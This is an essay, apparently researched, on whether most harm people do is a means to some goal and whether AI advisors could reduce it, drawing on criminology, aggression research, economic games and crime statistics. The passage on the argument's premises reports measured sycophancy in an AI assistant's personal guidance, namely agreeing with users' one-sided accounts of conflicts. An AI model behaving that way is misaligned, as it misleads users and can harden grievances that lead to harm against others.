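# Is most harmful human behavior instrumental, and would better advice reduce it?

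## The argument that better advice would reduce harm

Some people expect AI advisors, meaning chatbots and similar assistants that answer questions and recommend what to do, to reduce the harm that people do to one another. They believe that people who do harm are usually trying to get something else, such as money or safety, and would choose a harmless way of getting it if someone showed them one.

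The owner of a small shop takes much of its money in cash. Winter has been slow, and the owner has to pay a supplier by the end of the month and file a tax return soon after. Leaving some of the cash sales out of the return would cover the gap. The owner doesn't want to hurt anyone and doesn't think of this as stealing, but as a way to keep the shop going until spring.

A good advisor could change this decision in several ways. The owner may not know that many tax authorities let businesses pay in instalments. The supplier might accept half now, and there may be allowances the owner has never claimed. The advisor could also explain that an owner who hides income faces penalties and interest if an inspector compares the till with the bank deposits, and has to keep a set of false books consistent for years, including in front of a lender or a buyer. If the owner's problem is only one of timing,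 hiding income is a poor way to solve it. But an instalment plan only postpones the tax, while the owner never pays tax on hidden income unless someone finds out. Whether the honest route serves the owner as well therefore depends on the facts of each shop.

### Three kinds of harm

Harm here means leaving someone else worse off in a way they could fairly complain about, such as by injuring, cheating or humiliating them, or by putting them in serious danger. It need not be illegal or have a single identifiable victim. When the shop owner hides income, this harms other taxpayers and the honest shop across the road, which has to compete with an untaxed one. A bakery that wins its neighbor's customers by baking better bread does no harm in this sense.

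*Instrumental harm* is harm that someone does as a means to something else they want, such as money, safety or status. A seller who keeps quiet about a car's failing gearbox wants the price of a sound car and gets it by letting the buyer overpay. *Expressive harm* is harm that someone does because hurting, punishing or venting is itself what they want at that moment. A person who posts an ex-partner's private messages on the night of the break-up may only want the ex to suffer. *By-product harm* follows from what someone does, but they neither want it nor benefit from it. A drunk driver who wants to get home endangers everyone else on the road but gains nothing from the danger.

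Criminologists have long used a similar pair of terms. Miethe and Regoeczi (2009), in *Instrumental and Expressive Motives in Homicide Situations*, describe instrumental crimes as those that people commit for explicit future goals, such as acquiring money or improving their social position, and expressive crimes as often unplanned acts of anger, rage or frustration. They add that the distinction has its critics. The definitions above differ from theirs because they depend on what the person wants, not on whether the act was planned. Under these definitions, someone who spends a month arranging the public humiliation of a former boss does expressive harm.

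One can tell instrumental from expressive harm with a *substitution test*: would the person still do it if they could achieve the same goal just as easily without causing harm? Suppose the shop owner could get the same sum, on the same day, from a grant that takes no effort to claim. If the owner would then file an honest return, hiding income was a means to get the money. If the owner would still hide it out of a grudge against the tax office, the harm is at least partly expressive.

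The test can misclassify by-product harm as instrumental, because a drunk driver would presumably also accept a free taxi that was already waiting outside. One has to check separately whether the harm itself benefits the person. The shop owner gains the money that the treasury loses, whereas the driver gains nothing from endangering others and would get home just as well on an empty road.

*Advice* here means information or a recommendation given to someone who remains free to decide. The owner gets advice by asking an accountant whether a cash sale has to go on the return. Handing over a box of receipts and having the accountant file the return is delegation, and the accountant's own conduct then matters as much as the owner's. The same distinction applies to AI. A person can ask a chatbot how to answer an angry customer, or can let a software agent write and send the answer. The argument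 below is about advice, so any reduction in harm has to come through a decision that the person still makes.

### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument that better advice would reduce harm has five premises.

1. Most harm is a means to a goal.
2. A less harmful means would usually serve the person as well or better.
3. People miss that means for lack of information or judgment that advice can supply.
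4. They would ask in time, and they would follow the advice.
5. The advisor would point to the harmless means and would not make the harmful one easier.

If all five hold for most harmful acts, then giving everyone a good advisor should prevent a large share of them. If even one doesn't hold for a particular act, the argument fails for that act. For example, an owner who would gladly have taken an instalment plan but never asked anyone still hides the income.

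People who are hopeful about AI advice mostly rely on the third premise, that people go wrong for lack of information or judgment. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note that Forethought itself calls rough, makes their case well. It discusses tools that would help people make decisions they would endorse, though harm to others is only a small part of its subject. The note lists three gaps between how well people decide and how well they could. They know less than they might, because learning takes effort and attention is scarce. They lack a clear view of their own situation, because gathering information takes a lot of work. And under pressure they make choices that don't reflect their considered values. All three gaps are easy to find in the shop example, where the owner has never heard of the instalment plan, doesn't know how inspectors pick their cases, and is deciding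 late at night with the supplier's email open. Forethought thinks each gap can be closed in principle, and its example of a typical unforced error is signing a contract without reading the fine print.

The fifth premise is about the advisor's conduct. An honest account of how inspectors find hidden income also shows people how to hide it better. This is usually called *uplift*, the increase in someone's ability to do harm that comes from an advisor's help. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* answers part of this worry. It suggests that users collectively, if they could all be asked, might want AI models to steer people gently toward actions that benefit everyone involved and away from actions whose harm to others outweighs their benefits. It also counts a model's refusal to help with dangerous activities as a significant force in favor of well-meaning people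 over ill-meaning ones. The essay's view of how advisors ought to behave is not evidence that they behave that way, and a company that sells an assistant also has reasons to keep the user happy.

One known failure of this kind is *sycophancy*, an advisor's tendency to agree with and approve of the person asking. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures it in real conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant. An automatic grader, itself a version of Claude, found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship cases, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship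 guidance, though the company says it cannot tell how much of the change came from that training. The relationship figure is more worrying for the argument about harm, because someone deciding what to do to an ex-partner is very likely to bring a one-sided story.

### Why it is not enough that harm is a means

The first premise alone does not establish that better advice would reduce harm. Even if people do harm only to get something else, a harmful act can be a well-chosen way to get it, and an adviser may have no better way to offer.

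A landlord might keep foreign students' deposits when they leave the country, wanting the money but bearing the students no ill will. By the substitution test, this harm is plainly instrumental. The landlord has also noticed that these tenants hardly ever sue from abroad, and that new ones arrive each autumn who have never heard of the old ones. An advisor might point out a legal risk that the landlord has underrated, or appeal to the landlord's conscience. If the risk is small and the appeal fails, the advisor has no mistake left to correct. The substitution test concerns what the landlord would do if a harmless way to get the same money had no extra drawbacks. It doesn't establish that such a way exists. The second premise asserts that it does, and that claim needs separate evidence.

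Forethought's *Design Sketches* concedes the general point: "People can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world!" It still leans toward the view that it is better overall if people decide well by their own lights. That may be right across all human decisions, most of which hurt nobody, but it is less reassuring in the landlord's case.

A further difficulty is that mistaken beliefs also prevent some harm. Some people do harm because they underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know of a better option. Others refrain from harm that would benefit them because they overestimate the risk or don't know how to do it. An advisor that only made people's beliefs more accurate would lead some of the first group to refrain from harm and some of the second group to do it. Advice would reduce harm on balance only if the errors that lead to harm outnumber those that prevent it (covered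 by the third premise) or the advisor does more than inform (covered by the fifth).

### Anger and regret

It would also be a mistake to conclude that advice has nothing to offer a person whose goal is to hurt someone, even though no other means would achieve that goal. Some evidence about punishment seems to support that conclusion. Leroch (2019), in *Crime*, an encyclopedia entry on expressive crime and the law, describes expressive offenders as people who want to "make a statement" and not to "make a living". Leroch writes that policies that worsen the material consequences of an offense have often worked on people who offend to make a living, but may fail with expressive offenders, some of whom may even take the threat as a challenge and do more. An advisor who only recited the penalties would presumably have the same problem.

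Besides warning of penalties, an advisor can also point out that an act conflicts with other things the person wants. The person who posted an ex-partner's messages at midnight may be appalled the next morning. At midnight they wanted the ex to suffer, but they also had a more lasting wish to keep their friends and to be someone who does not do that sort of thing. If they would stand by that wish over the first, the post was a mistake by their own standards, much like a badly chosen investment. An advisor could have suggested waiting until morning, or writing the message without sending it. Forethought sketches a tool for such moments, a "guardian angel" that would warn people when they may be about to do something they could seriously regret and help them think about what they really want.

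So a regretted act of revenge is open to advice in a way that the landlord's calm and profitable theft is not. For expressive harm, the weak point is more likely to be the fourth premise, that people would ask in time. If expressive offenses are often unplanned, as Miethe and Regoeczi describe them, the person has very little time to consult anybody. Some people also plan their revenge, carry it out and remain glad of it, so advice cannot appeal to their regret.

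By-product harm falls outside the first premise because it is not a means to anything. It may still be among the easier kinds to advise against. A drunk driver gains nothing from the danger and would lose little by taking a taxi, so advice could help if it comes before the person starts driving.

### How many people now ask an AI

For most of history this argument would have had little practical use, because few people had a competent advisor available when they made a decision. The shop owner's accountant charges by the hour and isn't available at midnight. AI assistants have changed that quickly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. By the end of September ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported from the company's developer conference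 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

Even in the United States, many adults do not use chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

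People ask AI for personal advice in only a small share of conversations. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?"). Just over half of those conversations were about health or careers, 12% were about relationships and 11% were about personal finance. Counting people instead of conversations gives higher figures. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data that suggest up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. In the paper's own trial, three quarters of the people who received such advice later said that they had followed it.

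*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months, a broad category that included amusing oneself. Within this group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices, or about one in ten adult internet users. Just over half of the group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 30% had used it to explore how to deal with a legal matter. More than a third (35%) said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

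People might ask an AI for advice before doing something they are ashamed of. In the same survey, 39% of this group had told an AI things they would not tell other people. Someone thinking of hiding income has a reason not to raise it with an accountant, and may feel freer to ask an AI. But only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private, so some may still hold back.

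On money in particular, Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, reports a Gallup poll from the spring. About one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, and about a third went to a professional. Among the younger adults who had looked for advice, about a quarter used AI, and cost is often what keeps people of that age from hiring an adviser. Anthropic, too, found people telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Trust lags well behind use: only 3% of American adults had "a great deal" of confidence in AI's expertise on money. (Gallup ran the poll with Edward Jones, a financial services firm, which has some interest in how people see the alternatives to a human adviser.)

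None of these figures shows how often people consult an AI before doing something that would hurt someone else. Anthropic also notes that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed a person's mind or whom that person would have asked instead.

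## Why the line between means and end is disputed

The argument's first premise, that most harm is a means to a goal, assumes that one can tell means from ends. Psychologists and criminologists have argued about this since the 1960s. Some hold that there are two kinds of aggression, which respond to different remedies. Others think the distinction breaks down as soon as one asks why a particular person threw a punch. The dispute is mostly about violence, because there is little doubt about what most thieves and tax evaders want.

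### From hostile aggression to expressive crime

The psychologist Arnold Buss distinguished hostile from instrumental aggression in 1961. *Human Aggression*, a 2002 review by Anderson and Bushman, describes what psychologists came to mean by the two terms. Hostile aggression is an angry, unplanned reaction to a provocation, and its ultimate aim is to hurt the target. Instrumental aggression is a premeditated way of getting something else. Each term therefore combines several facts about an act that can vary independently: what the person wants, whether they are angry, whether they planned it and whether somebody provoked them.

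In 1964, Seymour Feshbach further distinguished a "drive to hit", which presumably follows frustration, from a learned drive to hurt somebody (Ramirez, 2009, *Some dychotomous classifications of aggression according to its function*). An advisor could suggest hitting a cushion to someone who only wants to hit something, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a particular man to suffer.

The child psychologists Kenneth Dodge and John Coie later shifted attention from the aim of an attack to what sets it off. *Reactive* aggression is a response to provocation or frustration, while in *proactive* aggression the aggressor starts the attack, expecting to gain something. Dodge and Coie built a rating scale for each type from a pool of twelve items, according to *Heterogeneity in the development of proactive and reactive aggression in childhood*. The proactive scale follows Albert Bandura's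 view that people learn to be aggressive because aggression is rewarded, and the reactive scale follows Leonard Berkowitz's view that aggression is an angry response to frustration.

Criminologists took up the distinction because they wanted to know whom punishment deters. Many doubted that it deterred anyone much. *Sanctions and Deviance*, a review of the early research, describes how released convicts often reoffended and how what evidence there was for deterrence came from particular offenses and circumstances. In 1967 William Chambliss proposed an explanation, sorting offenses by whether the act was a means or an end in itself and by whether the offender was committed to crime as a way of life. He concluded that the threat of punishment works best against instrumental offenses, whether or not the offender is a career criminal, and worst against expressive ones. Leroch argued much the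 same half a century later.

A few years later Thomas and Williams, in *Deterrence of Crime*, kept Chambliss's line between means and end but replaced his idea of commitment. They thought that whether people live by crime matters less than how attached they are to the particular act, meaning how they rank it against their alternatives and how much it is part of their self-image. Chambliss put murderers in the low-commitment group because most are not career criminals. Thomas and Williams moved them to the high-commitment group because many are firmly committed to using violence in certain situations, and the people around them may demand it.

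This changes the predicted order. Thomas and Williams expected punishment to work best against amateur property crime and most white-collar crime, and least against violence that the offender feels bound to commit. Between these, they expected it to deter an expressive act that means little to the person more easily than a professional thief's work. If they were right, an advisor would want to know how attached a person is to the act as well as what it is for.

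Thomas and Williams could test only part of this, because they had no data on commitment. They had 100 undergraduates and some of their own colleagues rank six felonies by how expressive they were: homicide, aggravated assault, sex offenses, auto theft, robbery and burglary. Using four earlier studies that compared the rate of each crime with the chance that it led to prison, they then ranked the felonies by how closely a higher chance of prison was associated with less crime. In three of the studies, this link was weaker for more expressive crimes, with rank correlations of −0.76, −0.64 and −0.64. In the fourth, the correlation was −0.04, which they suspected was due to how its author had measured deterrence.

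This is thin support, because correlations of that size turn up fairly often by chance when there are only six things to rank. The underlying data are also flawed, because the number of crimes known to the police went into both the crime rate and the estimated chance of prison. If the police in one place record more of the burglaries that happen there, the burglary rate goes up and the apparent chance of prison goes down, even if burglars behave the same everywhere. Police miss far fewer homicides, so this distortion should be smaller for homicide, and that difference alone could make burglary look easier to deter than homicide.

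### Mixed motives

The best-known attack on the distinction came in 2001 from Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson, psychologists who had used it themselves. They wrote that it had "outlived its usefulness" for describing human aggression because it confuses the aim of an act with the kind of thinking behind it and doesn't allow for acts with several motives. For example, a practiced robber who wants money may pull out a knife with hardly a thought, while the person from the previous section who wants to hurt a former boss spends a month patiently arranging the boss's humiliation.

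Anderson and Bushman proposed distinguishing immediate goals from ultimate ones. A robber and a man who beats someone up both have harm as an immediate goal, but the robber's ultimate goal is typically mainly profit, while the attacker's is mainly the harm itself. One act can also have more than one ultimate goal, as when a robber takes the money and enjoys frightening the clerk.

Sorting harm only by what the person wants avoids the first objection but doesn't fully escape the second, because the substitution test gives a yes-or-no answer. The robber who enjoys the clerk's fear might take free money instead, but might also want a little extra for giving up the fun. When motives are mixed, it is more informative to ask how much worse a harmless alternative could be before the person went back to the harmful one. A person who wants only the money would accept almost no reduction in the sum,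 while a person who half regrets the harm would accept a fairly large one.

In *Are Proactive and Reactive Aggression Meaningful Distinctions in Adolescents?*, Smeets, Oostermeijer and colleagues (2016) gave a 23-item questionnaire to 587 Dutch adolescents whom schools, clinics or the police had already identified as having behavior problems. The answers fell into three clusters: proactive aggression ("Used force to obtain money or things from others"), reactive anger at not getting one's way, and reactive anger at threats or teasing. The clusters were distinguishable, but adolescents who scored high on one tended to score high on the others, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.68.

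When Smeets and colleagues grouped the adolescents instead of the questions, they found no group that was only proactive. About 38% showed little aggression, another 38% were mainly reactive, and the remaining quarter were both reactive and proactive, some of them severely. In this sample, the young people who used force to get things also lost their temper. An advisor who found them a better way to get money would have addressed only some of their fights.

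Reported correlations between reactive and proactive aggression vary widely. Reviews that Smeets and colleagues cite put the correlation as high as 0.87, while a study that Ramirez cites found almost none (−0.10). A likely reason is that many questionnaires measure both how much a person fights and why. A teenager who fights constantly will say yes to fighting when teased and yes to fighting for status, simply because there are so many fights. When researchers adjust for how much a person fights, the two kinds of aggression separate much better. Both results can be true, because the reasons for violence can be of two distinct kinds even though the most violent people tend to have both.

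### If every attack serves a goal

A more radical objection is that all violence is instrumental, and that violence called expressive has a purpose outsiders have missed. James Tedeschi and Richard Felson set out this view in *Violence, Aggression, and Coercive Actions* (1994). As Anderson and Bushman summarize it, people use coercion to get something of value from the target, to exact justice for a perceived wrong, or to establish an identity, such as being tough. They choose by weighing the rewards, the drawbacks and the odds. Even an outburst may have a purpose, since hitting back makes the next provocation less likely.

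Martin Daly and Margo Wilson give a similar reading of killings that start with a trivial insult. In *Homicide* (1988) they treat many of these as contests for status between men, in places where a man who lets an insult pass can expect more of them. On their reading, a fatal fight over a spilled drink can be about status, which matters a great deal to both men. But Daly and Wilson are evolutionary psychologists, and the reason people evolved a certain anger need not be what an angry person wants. Even if men get furious at insults because fury once protected their standing, assuring a man that his standing is safe may not calm him. The substitution test is about what he wants now, which may be only to hurt the other man.

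Daly and Wilson emphasize status, but other researchers emphasize punishment. The sociologist Donald Black argued in *Crime as Social Control* (1983) that much crime is self-help, in which people with a grievance punish the offender themselves, often because they can't or won't go to the law. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further, arguing in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence feels morally right, or even required, to those who commit it. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, give examples including gangs that defend their turf, brothers who kill a sister to cleanse the family's honor, and members of the public who vote for capital punishment.

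These theories affect the distinction in different ways. Tedeschi and Felson would reclassify most apparently expressive violence as instrumental. Black, and Fiske and Rai, describe people who want the offender to suffer because they think the suffering is deserved. Under the definitions used here, that harm is expressive, even if the person is calm and principled.

Tedeschi and Felson's position helps the argument about advice less than it seems to. If anything a person wants counts as a goal, including the suffering of an enemy, then all deliberate harm is a means to a goal, and the first premise is true by definition. But that gives no reason to think that another means would do. The argument needs goals that one can describe without mentioning the harm, such as "getting 500 dollars" and perhaps "not looking weak in front of my friends". "Getting revenge for what he did" usually isn't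 such a goal. Tedeschi and Felson do usefully point out that an advisor shouldn't take an angry person's first description of what they want as final. Some people who say they want revenge would, on reflection, settle for respect or an apology.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders of the distinction mostly concede that pure cases are rare, but reply that researchers can still code how far an act leans one way or the other. Fox and Allen (2014), in *Examining the Instrumental-Expressive Continuum of Homicides*, analyzed 30 years of FBI homicide records and found support for a continuum, to which they added a distinction between offensive and defensive killings. Salfati (2000), in *Nature of Expressiveness and Instrumentality in Homicide*, studied 247 solved British killings and found that crime scenes differed most clearly in whether the victim's role for the offender was expressive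 or instrumental. Offenders' backgrounds divided along similar lines, but many offenders with one kind of background had left the other kind of crime scene. On this evidence, the labels describe killings better than they describe the people who commit them, and Smeets and colleagues found much the same with adolescents.

There is also some evidence that the two kinds of aggression involve different errors. In *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression*, Crick and Dodge (1996) asked 624 children aged 9 to 12 to interpret short imaginary scenes. They predicted that only reactively aggressive children would tend to see hostile intent when another child provoked them, and that only proactively aggressive children would think relatively well of aggression and its results. The findings at least partly supported these predictions.

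Treatment also differs between the two kinds of aggression. Ramirez writes that therapists treating reactive aggression concentrate on self-control, anger and problem-solving. For proactive aggression, they try to develop nonaggressive ways of getting the same results, change what the person gains from aggression, and build empathy. The argument for AI advice relies on finding people a better means, which is therefore an established approach to proactive aggression but not the main approach to reactive aggression. Therapy also takes much longer than giving a piece of advice.

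But the results of coding motives depend on where the coders put revenge. Simply Psychology's *Instrumental Aggression* reports that researchers classed 93.3% of homicides by psychopathic offenders as instrumental, against 48% of those by other offenders. The same article cites a 1987 study that put "material gain or revenge" into one category, which covered 45.2% of violent acts by psychopathic offenders and 14.6% of those by others. A psychologist interested in temperament may reasonably group a planned revenge killing with robbery, because the killing is a cold act. But an advisor can offer a robber another source of money, and has nothing comparable for someone who wants an enemy dead. Any count of instrumental harm that includes revenge will therefore overstate how much harm a better means could prevent.

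### Harm that brings no gain

Economists have tried to measure directly whether people want to harm others for its own sake. In a money-burning game, a player can destroy other people's money but cannot take it. Zizzo and Oswald (*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, 2001) ran such a game with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. The players first earned money by betting. Two players in each group received larger stakes and an extra gift only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. These players then had about £11 on average, and the others had about £6. At the end, each player could pay anonymously to destroy other players' winnings, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed.

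A purely self-interested player would pay nothing, but 62.5% paid, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. The share was nearly the same (62.3%) when Zizzo and Oswald left out the ten people who seemed not to have understood the instructions. In a further experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo put only one randomly chosen player's decision into effect. Almost half the players still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of what the others had.

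Spite is only one possible reason for burning other players' money. The players who had received no gifts considered whether others deserved their money. Favored players seem to have retaliated in advance because they expected the others to burn their money anyway. Burning money to undo an unfair advantage is instrumental by the substitution test, because if the experimenter had raised everyone to £11, a player who only wanted equality would have had no reason to destroy anything.

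Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) suggested that some people simply enjoy being nasty. In their version of the game, random losses hid some players' choices to burn a partner's money, so the victim couldn't tell whether the partner or chance was to blame. More players burned money when their choices were hidden. Abbink and Sadrieh took this as a sign of spite that people normally hold back for fear of being seen.

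Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to distinguish between spite, concern for equality and retaliation. They gave each of 300 Czech and Slovak students 60 crowns and let them destroy 30 crowns of a partner's money for free. The students chose whether to do so without knowing what the partner would do, assuming the partner had burned money, and assuming the partner had not. In another round, they had only 30 crowns and faced a richer partner who could do nothing to them. A spiteful person would burn money every time. Someone who cared about equality would burn the richer partner's money, while someone who was only retaliating would leave it alone.

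Only 1.7% of the students, or five people, behaved spitefully. Another 6% acted out of a dislike of inequality, 45.3% never burned anything in the decisions used to classify them, and 45% burned a partner's money only if the partner burned theirs. Staněk and colleagues also did not find that people were nastier when they had cover, although their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting the earlier effect. Some of the five spiteful students may not have wanted to hurt anyone, since the experiment couldn't distinguish a wish to harm from a wish to come out ahead.

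The stakes were tiny and the players were students, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common spite is elsewhere. Retaliation in this game is expressive harm by the definitions used here, because it doesn't recover the lost money or protect the player, and strangers who never learn each other's names have no reputation to defend. Yet it depended on a belief about what the other person had done or was about to do, and such beliefs can be wrong. When Jauernig and Uhl (2019) let players bind themselves in advance not to burn anyone's money, others attacked them less often. An advisor could sometimes do something similar by giving an angry person good reason to think that the other side means no harm. A sycophantic advisor who hears a one-sided story does the opposite. If the other side does mean harm, however, accurate advice only confirms the grievance.

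Punishment experiments show that people can hold grievances over things outsiders would not call wrong. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had people in 16 cities play in groups of four. Each player chose how much to put into a common pot that benefited everyone, and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Many players punished those who had put in too little, as most economists expected, but some also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they themselves had. This was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. One explanation is that players who had been punished blamed the generous contributors and took revenge on them.

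Enjoyment of cruelty appears to be uncommon. In *Evil* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister estimated that only around one perpetrator in twenty really enjoys inflicting harm. This is a rough judgment from case studies and other people's research, and nobody has a proper count. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* similarly reports that toddlers are significantly more likely to tug at another child's toy than to hit or kick someone for no apparent reason, and that much of the force they use is a response to something another child did. If most expressive harm is retaliation, an advisor will rarely face someone who simply enjoys hurting people, and will much more often face someone who thinks the victim deserves it.

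### Why sympathy may not stop a punisher

An advisor could take the obvious step of reminding people that their victim is a human being. Rai and colleagues ran five online experiments that suggest this works for some kinds of violence and not for others. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as a failure to see that another person can think, plan, feel pain and have emotions like love or anger. They contrasted instrumental violence with moral violence, in which people think the victim deserves it.

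In one experiment, 363 Americans imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for it, and others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read only that he was a man. The rest read that he was called John, was 29, had brown hair and eyes, and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. When money was the motive, this description lowered people's willingness to hurt him from 4.64 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. When punishment was the motive, it made no difference (4.04 without the description and 4.13 with it). The difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), so this experiment alone would be weak evidence.

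The other studies fit the same pattern. Rai and colleagues asked 101 people about drone strikes. Those who saw Iraqi civilians as less human were more willing to accept strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but approval of killing ISIS terrorists was not clearly related to how human people thought the terrorists were. In another experiment, some people imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10, and they then saw the stranger as less human than did people who imagined no harm. Imagining the same act as punishment for an evil person did not have this effect. When the evil person was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, imagining the punishment made people see *more* of a mind there. Rai and colleagues suggest this is because punishment makes sense only if the victim can understand it.

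These experiments covered only opinions and imagined acts, and no participant hurt anyone. Critics also objected that the definition of dehumanization was too narrow, since people who call their enemies rats or vermin may be doing something it doesn't cover. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that they had chosen a narrow definition on purpose. Even so, the experiments give an advisor a reason to find out why someone wants to do harm before appealing to their sympathy. The landlord who keeps foreign students' deposits may reconsider after hearing about one of the students, but the same appeal may not work on a man who wants to punish an enemy, because he already believes his enemy can suffer and wants him to.

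### Three acts and the substitution test

Suppose a man plans to shoot the person he thinks killed his brother. Whether the shooting is instrumental depends on what he would accept instead. If he would put the gun away once the police arrested the killer, the shooting is a means to justice. A lawful conviction would not be a harm in the sense used here, because the killer could not fairly complain about it. If his friends expect him to act, and he would be relieved if someone they all respect told them to leave it to the courts, he is protecting his standing. If he wants to do the killing himself, no substitute will do, though that desire may be less fixed than it seems. Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014) found that punishment satisfies people if the offender shows that they understand why they were punished, which suggests that some avengers want an acknowledgment at least as much as a death.

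An advisor could help the first of these men bring evidence to the police, though this may be of little use in a city where most murders go unsolved. It could ask any of them how he knows he has the right person, and who will retaliate against his other brother afterward. Thomas and Williams's idea of commitment also matters here, because a man who has always thought of himself as someone who avenges his family has more to give up than one who is only furious tonight.

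A man who beats his partner to stop her from seeing her friends is using violence as a means, since he wouldn't beat her if she stayed at home without it. But his goal is itself a harm. She would be worse off obeying him, and could fairly complain about it, even if he never hit her. The test requires a harmless way to reach the same goal, and there is none. A "better means" in the ordinary sense might be to control her money or her phone, which carries less risk of arrest and could leave her just as trapped, so an advisor who helped him pursue his goal could easily make the harm worse.

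In his case, advice can change the goal or his view of what he will lose by pursuing it. If he fears that she will leave, an advisor can point out that beatings and confinement are good reasons to leave. That might move a man who wants to keep the relationship, but it would probably do little for one who thinks he has a right to obedience. The partner may be the more promising person to advise, since she has every reason to want accurate information about her legal options and how to get out safely. The five premises concern only what the person doing the harm would ask and decide, so they leave out any harm that advice to victims might prevent.

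Suppose a man kills a politician whose party he believes is destroying the country. If he would not have done it had the party been certain to lose the next election, the killing was a means to a political end. An advisor could then argue that assassinations tend to discredit a cause, and show him other ways to work for it. If he would have killed the politician anyway, for what the party had already done, the killing was a punishment. The attack could also be both. He may think the politician deserves to die, but regard the driver and bodyguard much as some of Rai and colleagues' participants regarded the Iraqi civilians, as people whose deaths must be accepted to reach the target. If he could reach the politician alone, an appeal to sympathy might then save the bodyguard but not the politician.

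For a killer of this kind, the beliefs that matter are about guilt. Some are factual, such as that a politician took part in a plot the killer has read about, and a patient advisor with good sources might correct them. He also holds the moral beliefs that the offense deserves death and that he should be the one to inflict it. An advisor can argue against those too, but it would then be trying to change what he wants, which is much harder than finding him a better way to get it.

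## How much harm is instrumental, by different measures

Whether the first premise is true, that *most* harm is a means to a goal, depends on how one measures harm. Most offenses that victims report are thefts or frauds. But among American killings whose cause the police know, more arise from arguments than from robberies and other felonies, and air pollution kills far more people than murderers do. The agencies that compile these figures rarely record what the offender wanted, so most of the sorting below uses the type of offense as a rough guide to motive.

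### Offenses that victims report

Surveys of victims are the best source on common crimes, because many victims never go to the police. The British statistics office, the ONS, estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 9.7 million crimes in the year to June 2026. About 4.5 million of these were frauds and 2.7 million were thefts, together 74% of the total. Violence accounted for 939,000, about a tenth. The rest were computer misuse, criminal damage and robbery. If nearly all thieves and fraudsters want money or goods, roughly three quarters of these crimes were instrumental.

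The American figures point the same way. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports 13.1 million property crimes and 6.7 million violent ones. About two thirds of the total looks instrumental, counting the 640,000 robberies and all the property crimes except half a million cases of trespassing in which nobody tried to steal anything. Most of the rest is assault. The total excludes fraud, which would raise the instrumental share further.

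However, the British total leaves out much of the harm that people do to those they know. The ONS reports domestic abuse, stalking, sexual victimization and harassment separately, as numbers of people affected and not as numbers of incidents. In the year to March 2026, about 4.7 million people experienced domestic abuse, 1.9 million experienced stalking and 1 million experienced sexual victimization, with some people in more than one group. Suppose that each victim of domestic abuse suffered only one incident and that none of these incidents is already in the 9.7 million. The total then rises to 14.4 million, and the share of theft and fraud falls to half. Many victims suffer abuse repeatedly, so the true share could be lower still. (The estimate for domestic abuse was 3.8 million a year earlier, and the ONS thinks that changes to the questionnaire probably account for some of the increase.)

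Some domestic abuse is instrumental. For example, a man may beat his partner to keep her away from her friends, though in that case the goal is also harmful.

Victim surveys also miss a lot of instrumental harm. The British survey doesn't cover crimes without a specific victim or crimes against businesses, such as the 520,000 cases of shoplifting that the police recorded in the same year. It would miss the shop owner's hidden income and most fraud by employees against their employers. Bribery is another large omission. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions*, which draws on data from 139 countries, reports that roughly 17% of people who had dealt with a public official in the past year had paid a bribe or been asked for one.

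Counting offenses is also different from counting decisions. A fraudster who sends the same message to a million phones may defraud hundreds of people, whereas a man who starts a fight outside a pub usually hurts one or two. An advisor would have to change one mind in each case. Counting offenses therefore probably overstates how many harmful decisions are instrumental. It is hard to tell by how much, because victims of fraud seldom know who defrauded them or how many other victims that person had.

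### Killings worldwide

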